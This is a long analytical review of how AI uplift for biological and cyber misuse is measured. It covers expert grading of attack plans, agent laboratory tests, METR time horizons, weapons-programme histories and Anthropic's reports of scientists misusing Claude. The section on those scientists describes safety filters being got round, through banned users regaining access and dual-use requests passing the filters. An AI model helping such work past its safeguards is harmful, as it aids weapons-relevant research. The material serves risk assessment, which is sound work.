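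Changes in the scores did not match the experts' judgment either. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on the virology test (56%) and on both long tasks (0.77 and 0.91), but Deloitte's expert panel judged it the more capable model. Anthropic attributes the lower scores on the long tasks to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded. This is only one pair of models, and the score differences are small.

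### Judging a plan without trying it

A grader might approve a plan that would fail for a reason nobody foresaw, or reject one for an error that would turn out to be harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test the biological designs from these exercises, so it cannot tell directly whether they would work.

Experts also disagree. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With three raters, replacing one could change the overall verdict.

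Researchers could measure the graders' accuracy by having them grade harmless protocols, some known to work and some known to fail, without telling them which are which. The UK AI Security Institute has done something similar, trying out some AI-written procedures in a laboratory to check its scoring system. A blind test would show whether experts are too strict or too lenient about laboratory work, but not how well they judge an entire attack plan.

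With so few plans, the true rate of viable plans could be substantial even if every plan fails. If each of n independent plans has the same chance p of being viable, the chance that none is viable is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p. None of the twelve protocols written with Mythos Preview was viable, so the true rate could be as high as 22%. For the five teams that used Mythos 5, it could be as high as 45%. These limits are probably too high for the protocols, since even the best had two fatal errors and most had at least four.

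A finding of "no viable plan" is good evidence that the model could not give people like the participants a complete, workable plan within the time allowed, but much weaker evidence that they could never produce one. Participants had 16 hours and submitted once, while a real actor could spend months, ask other people, and revise the plan after something failed. Revision is difficult because a failed experiment often doesn't reveal which step was wrong, and a protocol with four fatal errors can fail in the same way after someone has corrected three of them. But a persistent person can make progress with a plan that is imperfect at the start.

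Nor would a viable plan show that its author could do the laboratory work, get the materials or keep the project secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card, which describes an exercise with two scientific scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts on those viruses. If specialists with the best available model can't score above 3, the low scores may reflect a strict rubric or too little time as much as a weakness in the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, so Mythos 5.2 evidently saved people more time even though feasibility scores stayed low.

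Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's overall judgement but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Outsiders can't easily settle these questions, because developers have good reason to keep the plans and detailed rubrics secret. Readers of the card must trust that an error marked as fatal really was fatal. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, recommends larger exercises with people and independent risk assessments. Independent specialists with access to the confidential material could regrade a sample of the plans and publish how often they agreed with the original graders, without revealing what any plan contained.

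## Tests of AI agents, from simulated tasks to physical results

In most of the studies so far, a model gave advice and a person had to act on it. An AI agent can take some of those steps itself. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, without relying on a novice who might misunderstand the advice or reject a correct answer. Trials that measure how well people use a model could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

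Unlike benchmark questions, agent tests give the model a goal and a set of tools, then check what it produces. The tools might include a command line, web search and specialised software, and the model has to decide which to use and in what order. If the goal was a working program, the evaluator runs it and gives no credit for a convincing explanation of why it should work.

### Degrees of realism

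Agent tests vary in how closely they resemble laboratory work. In the simplest, the agent writes a text, such as a procedure, and a grader judges it. In a simulation, software calculates what would have happened in a real laboratory. This catches impossible instructions, but the simulation includes only the problems that its programmers put in.

A test of a single physical step is more demanding because a real machine has to handle real liquids. The most realistic test would be a whole project, in which the agent also had to obtain materials, notice when something went wrong, and use the product of each step in the next. None of the biology tests below covers a whole project.

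### A laboratory robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on practical molecular biology. One task was to design DNA pieces for a routine joining procedure. Another was to program a liquid-handling robot, which moves small measured volumes between containers, to carry out such a procedure. For the robot task, the agent could search the web and try its program in the manufacturer's simulator before submitting it. An automatic checker then gave partial credit for things like using the right liquids in the right volumes.

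All eight models did better than the median expert. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming. They spent 175 hours on the benchmark without AI, with up to five hours for each task. Nine of them tried the robot task and averaged 0.20 out of 1, while the models averaged between 0.51 and 1.00. Two models got full marks on all ten of their attempts.

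The median expert scored almost nothing on the DNA design task, so beating that expert was easier than it sounds. The twelve experts who tried it averaged 0.33, but the paper's averages and percentiles fit a pattern in which seven scored zero or close to it, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally do this task by hand or with a dedicated design tool instead of writing a program, and that several experts made coding mistakes. The results show that models are much better than most of these biologists at turning a known procedure into code, but they are weaker evidence that the models are better at biology.

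The team also ran the robot task on a real robot, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model not among the eight. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, sent it webcam photographs of the robot, and told it which liquid each container held and how concentrated the DNA was. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. The assistant loaded the program unchanged and, if it would not run, passed the error message back to the model.

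The team confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments joined the DNA correctly. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, because at that rate all three experiments would still succeed about 5% of the time. The experiment was also about as easy as a real one can be, because the DNA piece to be inserted came with the kit as a control, which laboratories use to confirm that the kit works.

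Still, the robot removed an obstacle that had stopped many beginners. In Active Site's trial, fewer than half of the novices with a workable plan for joining DNA managed to carry it out by hand.

### Why the physical runs went better than the simulation

The model succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation, the reverse of what most people would expect. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model decided for itself when it had finished the simulated test. It could check its work in the simulator but did not always do so thoroughly, so it could hand in a program with mistakes that a proper check would have caught. In the laboratory, the assistant kept trying the program until it ran.

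Most of the errors were mistakes in using the robot's programming language, such as the wrong name for a type of plate or a wrong command for the gripper. The model consistently fixed these in one try after seeing the error message. If this explanation is right, the advantage came from the assistant's persistence and had little to do with the physical setting. An evaluator might get the same improvement in simulation by refusing to accept a program until it ran without errors.

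The difference in scoring may also have helped. The simulated test checks a list of requirements, while the physical test depends on whether the right DNA comes out. A program could miss a requirement and still produce the right DNA.

In the chemistry benchmark AISLE, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did far worse on real instruments than in simulation. Models in AISLE had to discover a recipe by experiment, whereas o4-mini-high was given printed instructions for a procedure known to work, so little else was likely to go wrong once its program ran. An agent's performance should drop most between simulation and a real laboratory when the remaining problems don't show up as software errors.

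### Designs, software and simulated projects

RAND studied whether AI agents can get from a computer design to physical DNA. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the newest of the eight models tested could reliably produce designs suitable for a laboratory synthesis machine. In a physical test, bacteria produced a harmless glowing protein from a design by an agent using the older o3 model.

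A second RAND study, Lee, Worland and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), examined whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biological software. The agents managed the initial interactions, which could lower the expertise a user needs. But operating the software is only a first step, and Lee and colleagues recommend separate tests of whether agents can design anything useful with it.

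Some agents can already build such software. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on ReproBAIT, in which an agent reproduces a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. A version of the model without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks and sometimes exceeded the published baseline. This is a strong result on realistic work, but the agent could do all of that work on a computer because the product is a program.

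The test closest to a whole laboratory project was a simulation. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of the evaluation, by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, all without human guidance after it started.

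That covers much of what question-based benchmarks leave out, including recovery from mistakes. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a good result would show that the model could manage the work if it had such a laboratory and if real equipment and samples failed in the ways the simulation allowed for.

### Automated laboratories

Models already choose experiments in some real laboratories. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which GPT-5 proposed experiments and a robotic laboratory ran them. At the start, one of the researchers did not know whether models could design a single working experiment. In two months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier published result.

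The number of tests helps explain the success. If a robot can run thousands of experiments and measure each result, the model can often be wrong, as long as it learns from the results and proposes something slightly better. A person with only one sample and one attempt would need much better judgement.

AutoDNA, an automated system for DNA experiments, similarly combines planning and physical work. A user describes the aim of an experiment in ordinary language. AI agents then plan the procedure, operate the hardware, monitor the instruments and adjust the procedure in response to the results.

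Setting up such an experiment can still take a lot of human work. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps for a single robot experiment (PNNL, 2026). PNNL has built an agent called AutoLabs to translate scientists' goals into instructions much faster. It currently works with one robot, which researchers use to study battery materials.

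*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this translation is difficult because the experiment's aim, quantities, equipment limits and feedback all have to stay consistent from the written procedure to the code to the physical run. A procedure that reads well can still be impossible to run on the available machine.

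Automation can also produce results faster than people can check them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives the example of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. A 2023 *Nature* paper reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials by itself in a matter of days. The paper needed a correction after outside researchers raised questions about the materials.

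| Test | What the agent did | What people did or provided |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot runs by Liu and colleagues | Calculated volumes and wrote the program | Chose the experiment, supplied the kit and photographs, passed on error messages, tested the product |
| RAND's DNA design study | Designed the DNA and wrote a laboratory procedure | Made minor changes to the procedure, then made and tested the DNA |
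| Software study by Lee and colleagues | Chose biological software and began to operate it | Set the tasks and judged the attempts |
| Simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 | Planned the project and carried it out in simulation | Set the goal and built the simulated facility |
| Protein project with GPT-5 | Analysed data and proposed experiments | Set the goal and provided the robotic laboratory |
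| AutoDNA | Planned, ran and adjusted experiments | Stated the aim and provided the equipment |

The agents took over more of the thinking than of the physical preparation. None of them had to find a laboratory, pay for it, or explain its purpose to a supplier.

### Time horizons for digital tasks

If physical work alone caused the gap between test scores and real results, the gap should disappear when the goal is digital. Software development is a good way to test this because an agent can do all the work on a computer and researchers have a lot of data.

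METR measures models' ability at such work with the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, its horizon is two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

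The usual analysis assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need. If t is that time and h is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50%. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 95% of the time on tasks one nineteenth as long. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then be 95% reliable only on tasks of up to about 1.4 hours. (The value of b is invented for illustration.) This matters for any project with many steps, because a 50% chance at each of five steps gives only a 3% chance of finishing.

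*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The speed of improvement is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

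Equal increases on METR's chart may also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

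Even so, the trend is hard to dismiss. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, so a task's length alone doesn't prevent them from finishing it.

### Work without a clear answer

Agents do less well when success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes two METR tests of judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has a physical component.

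The article links this weakness to training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for success. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction or in much laboratory work.

Records from AI companies also suggest that benchmark tasks are easier than everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how they use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

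The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a general index of capability. But OpenAI's own figures show a gap in the same direction. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Going by METR's figures, we would expect agents to succeed at that rate on much longer tasks. Staff may give agents vaguer or harder tasks than a benchmark designer would, which would explain some of the difference. If so, benchmarks leave out some of what makes real work difficult.

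In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Code that passes its tests

Sometimes the product passes every automatic check and is still not good enough. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from public software projects and uses automatic tests to check whether they have fixed each one. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

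If a hypothetical 70% of an agent's fixes passed the tests and maintainers rejected half of those, only 35% of its fixes would be usable without changes. METR warns that taking the benchmark score at face value could overstate how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback. In practice, a maintainer can return the code with comments, and the agent can revise it.

The study is only a partial guide to harmful uses, because the standard for success may be different. A maintainer has to work with the code for years and may reject a working fix because it is badly organised. Someone who needs a program to work once has no reason to care how it is organised, so the automatic tests may be a better measure of its usefulness to them than the maintainers' verdict.

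The gap between passing a test and succeeding in practice could be smaller or larger in laboratory work than in software, depending on what the test leaves out. Nobody has to approve of a laboratory procedure's style, but an error that automatic checks don't cover can ruin the experiment.

### Software developers with and without AI

METR has also studied whether AI tools make software developers more productive. Its best-known trial used data from February to June 2025 and found that the tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. Many people had expected a speedup, and the result became a common example of the gap between benchmark scores and results in practice.

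The METR uplift study was never strong evidence about AI assistance in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses its result, assuming that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%, and the original result is compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups.

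The result is also out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The measured speed-up was probably too small because the developers who expected to benefit most were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on developers' speed.

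Developers also told METR that they had begun to attempt different types of tasks that suited AI agents. This makes uplift harder to define, because an agent might save someone little time on their previous work but let them finish something they would never have tried before. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect, and people's own estimates are weaker evidence than measured results.

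Developers are reluctant to give up AI, so a newer study design gives it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

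This is one task in a pilot study, and it measures the difference between two models rather than the full benefit of AI. But it shows that a newer model can make a large difference to people's results on real technical work, so the 2025 developer trial is a poor reason to expect little uplift from the models of late 2026.

Researchers could use the same design in a laboratory by comparing a new model with an old one whose effect they had already measured. They would need a result they could score by degrees, such as the number of healthy cells, because a pass or fail would give much less information from the same number of people. Few biological results are as easy to measure as a program's speed, which researchers can test within minutes and as often as they like.

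### Cyberattacks

An attacker can often carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers. The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on simulated networks, which can run the same software as real ones. A simulated network can therefore resemble its target much more closely than a simulated laboratory can resemble a real one, but it may still lack people who notice an intrusion and respond.

Outside the tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted intrusions had risen markedly since September. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

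A rise in incidents doesn't show how many would have happened without AI, but the reported change is consistent with the results of agent tests. Agents are good at long sequences of digital work with quick feedback. They are weak at coming up with original ideas, but this matters little to an attacker who can reuse a known method against a poorly protected target.

Cheap repetition also makes up for low reliability. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

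1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. An agent can make fifty attempts at a digital task quickly, and an attacker may not care which of fifty targets is vulnerable. An average success rate of 5% would be a low benchmark score but could be enough to do damage.

### What carries over to biology

Agents are already good at programming a robot for a known procedure and at rebuilding published biological software. Their results in software engineering give good reason to expect further improvement in the computer-based parts of a biological project. A low score from an older model is therefore a poor guide to how well the next one will do this work.

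Quick, inexpensive repetition carries over much less well to physical experiments. If a biological experiment takes a week, fifty attempts in a row take nearly a year, and each uses up materials. Attempts are also not independent when they share an undiscovered mistake, and if that mistake is fatal to the procedure, the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Automated laboratories can make repeated testing easier, as the project with 36,000 tests shows, but only where a robot can run many small experiments at once and each gives a clear measurement. Such a laboratory might remove much of the need for manual skill, but a person would still need access to one.

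A less obvious difference is the feedback agents get. When o4-mini-high used the wrong name for a plate, the software reported an error and the model corrected it. If the assistant had given the model the wrong DNA concentration, the program would have run without reporting an error, and the first sign of trouble might have been a failed experiment with several possible causes. Agents' record of fixing errors that software reports is therefore weak evidence that they would find unreported ones.

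Researchers could test this directly with harmless experiments. They could give an agent a working program but mislabel one container, then count how often the agent notices a problem in the results and finds the cause. The three AISLE runs in which equipment drifted without warning were a small test of this kind, and the model failed all of them.

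## Past weapons programmes and observed misuse of AI

Participants in trials do harmless tasks or stop at a written plan, so researchers never follow a real attempt to cause harm from start to finish. Histories of weapons programmes come closer to doing so. Several programmes had money, equipment and scientists with years of training, and most still failed. The programmes described here ended before language models existed, so they can't show what AI would have changed, but they do show which obstacles remained for people who could already read and understand the published science.

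### Five weapons programmes

Much of the debate goes back to *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She compared the large American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with three smaller, secret ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Her evidence includes interviews with former staff of the two large programmes. The figures below are her estimates.

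| Programme | Length | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons, but none based on engineered agents |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

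Programmes that spent more did not reliably get better results. The Soviet programme cost about fifty times as much as the American one and started 20 years earlier, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the two had achieved about the same by the 1960s. She thinks the main barrier was the difficulty of acquiring, keeping and passing on specialised knowledge, and that most programmes worked in ways that made this more difficult.

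In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading civilian scientists who joined a new Soviet facility in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists told her that it had taken them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

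Teams also lost knowledge when they moved or split up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*). A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

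The same problem can occur without a move. In the early 2000s, the US government struggled to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads after specialists had retired. The historian Alex Spelling recalls this example from the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which contains four scholars' reviews of the book and its author's reply.

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that secret programmes restrict the spread of knowledge more than open ones do, and that small groups face the same constraints as large states. People hiding a project can't freely consult colleagues, and they may choose staff for loyalty over skill, as Iraq's government did when it replaced professional scientists with party loyalists.

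Management failed differently in each programme. Soviet staff sometimes faked results to satisfy their superiors. The American programme had no senior figure to keep political leaders informed and committed, so projects stopped and started. South Africa's director had almost complete freedom and used the programme's resources for personal gain.

### What counts as failure

These histories support the general point that people with good scientific knowledge can still fail to make a weapon. They are weaker evidence about which obstacle mattered most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the outcomes to the combined effect of three factors inside a programme and five outside it. With eight factors and only five programmes, many explanations would fit the outcomes.

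One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, suggests another explanation, that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have helped it because scientists could avoid interference from Moscow, while Iraqi scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that political authorities interfered in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's programme shows freedom alone doesn't produce good work. Both explanations are plausible, and there are too few programmes to tell which is right.

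Hymans also objects that the book never clearly defines success. Armies want weapons that are precise and predictable and don't endanger their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of that, so a programme could fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. According to Hymans, an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. This was years before the Soviet military had the finished weapon it wanted.

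Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote in the book does define a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. She regards the 1979 release as an accident involving an unfinished product.

Her definition leaves out smaller harms, such as a 1984 attack in which a religious group in Oregon made hundreds of people ill. She excluded it because the group used a crude method meant for local contamination. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme achieved its sponsors' main aim, which was to supply poisons for assassinations. The historical record is therefore more reassuring about mass-casualty weapons than about biological harm in general.

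### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant of the five to fears about terrorists using AI, because it was not a state. In 1995, when it had about 10,000 members in Japan, it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing and injuring people. It had also attempted several biological attacks, apparently without harming anyone.

Little was known about the biological programme until Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, published the results of interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, summarises their findings and discusses what they mean for other groups. (He had worked on an early stage of the research.)

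The cult owned about two dozen properties in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. One senior member was a medical doctor. Another, the head of its biological programme, had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practical experience with the kind of organism the cult mostly worked on.

Poor organisation was a large part of the problem. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, chose the projects, which also included research into earthquake machines, and the cult tended to lose interest in them quickly. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police didn't know about them. It didn't resume serious biological work until 1992.

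Bleek considers the cult's failure *overdetermined*, meaning that it had several causes, each probably sufficient on its own. An AI model that removed only one obstacle would therefore probably not have changed the outcome. The cult might also have ignored good advice, since it went ahead with one series of attacks after its own tests had shown no sign that the material worked.

However, Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. Aum's members also kept trying for years, and eventually killed people with a different type of weapon.

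### The argument that tacit knowledge is overrated

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who worked alone from written sources and carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this and other cases, they identify elements of technical success that a language model could explain in words.

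Researchers questioned three models from 2024 about a sensitive virology procedure and judged that the models gave accurate guidance. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated person in developing biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that someone without an organisation or a teacher can sometimes master difficult technical work, but not how often, because Brent and McKelvey chose it as an example of success. It also comes from chemistry, which may be easier than biology to learn from instructions. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, who led the research on Aum Shinrikyo, as saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe. Aum is some evidence for this, since it killed people with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

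The conversations with models are evidence of how good their advice is, not of what a user could do with it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, very few novices completed the core tasks, even with newer models. Those tasks differed from the procedure Brent and McKelvey asked about, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a model's advice is enough.

In SecureBio's essay on tacit knowledge, Jia and colleagues estimate how long it takes to learn each type of laboratory skill. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and are roughly as follows.

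| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Many ordinary people learn the basic skills of biology. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some of them in high school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people had teachers and a working laboratory, so these numbers are better evidence that the skills can be learned than that a person could easily learn them alone and in secret.

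Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but point out that some expertise may be both very hard to acquire and unnecessary for causing harm.

### Where the two sides disagree

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the opposing view a "de-skilling" narrative, the claim that each new technology lets untrained people do what once took experts. She notes that people have made this argument about a series of technologies since the 1980s, and thinks they are now repeating it about AI.

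Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different actors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly studied organisations that wanted weapons capable of mass casualties, and her argument does not require basic techniques to take years to learn. Jia and colleagues are concerned with the simplest forms of misuse by an individual. Both sides would probably agree about the Soviet factory, whose staff spent three years adjusting a procedure to local conditions. SecureBio's scientists estimate that learning to make such adjustments takes "months to years".

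They do disagree about whether a less ambitious project could avoid the slow part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people always have to adapt written instructions to a new place, because the water, equipment and staff differ. Jia and colleagues think that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. The answer probably varies between procedures. Researchers could study this by giving beginners in several laboratories the same instructions for harmless procedures and counting how many succeed without changing anything.

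Researchers also disagree about whether AI's advice can replace experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without knowledge of the field can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't confer manual skill. Brent and McKelvey think a model can put much of what matters into words. The later analysis of the DNA task in Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. Unworkable plans held many novices back, but some of those with a workable plan succeeded without a teacher.

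Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection about integration, the work of joining the stages of a weapons project, is harder to answer. Her article on de-skilling criticises threat assessments for concentrating on the first stage, when somebody designs or obtains a weapons agent. Later stages need different skills, a product that works at one stage can fail at the next, and the people responsible for each stage have to coordinate. Benchmarks and most trials test tasks separately, so they provide almost no evidence about integration.

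Her historical evidence about integration comes from groups of people, but AI might change how many people a project needs. Secrecy hindered these projects partly because staff who needed each other's knowledge could not talk freely. If one person with AI could do work that once took several specialists, the project would have fewer people to coordinate and fewer secrets to keep. Nobody has shown that current models can do this for a whole physical project, but assessments of laboratory skill alone would not measure this effect.

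Hear This Idea's interview includes a story about Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asking former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. They said it would be easy. When she asked them to go through the whole process, they kept mentioning more skills and people that a group would need, and concluded that it was not so simple. Experts' opinions can depend heavily on the question, which is a good reason to ask about each stage separately. But going through the steps of almost any task makes it sound harder, so the second answer isn't necessarily more accurate than the first.

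### Scientists who used Claude

Records of how people use AI could avoid one weakness of the historical evidence, which is that it predates AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. The company said it knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm.

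The users were working scientists, and several had ties to state-supported research. They used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked requests for help with a research grant application. The proposed work could have helped researchers develop vaccines or treatments, but could also have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. It banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI developers, but the platform's operator had access again within days. Claude later helped edit written results from the same research.

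In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning studies, analysing data and writing. The safety filters had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete funding application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not block this because the proposed research was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge might help someone strengthen one.

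The last two cases involved substances with both medical and harmful uses. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. The researcher may have been trying to conceal something, but scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

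Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and used its findings to improve its safeguards. It argues that a filter can't reliably detect a user's intentions when technical work has several possible uses, so developers should offer their most capable biology models only to users they have vetted. This conclusion is reasonable given such cases, although outsiders can't examine the conversations behind it.

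Anthropic had established that the research could contribute to biological weapons, but not that anybody was making one. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from biological weapons made with Claude's help. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* overstated the evidence by reporting that the researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

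Even the people working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist who honestly describes a project as medical may not know what its sponsor wants from it.

The scientists in these cases also differed from the novices in most uplift trials, because they were already trained and some evidently had laboratories and colleagues. They used AI to save time on planning, analysis and writing. A trial with novices would not measure that kind of uplift, and a scientist who already has the other things a project needs may be able to make more use of the time saved.

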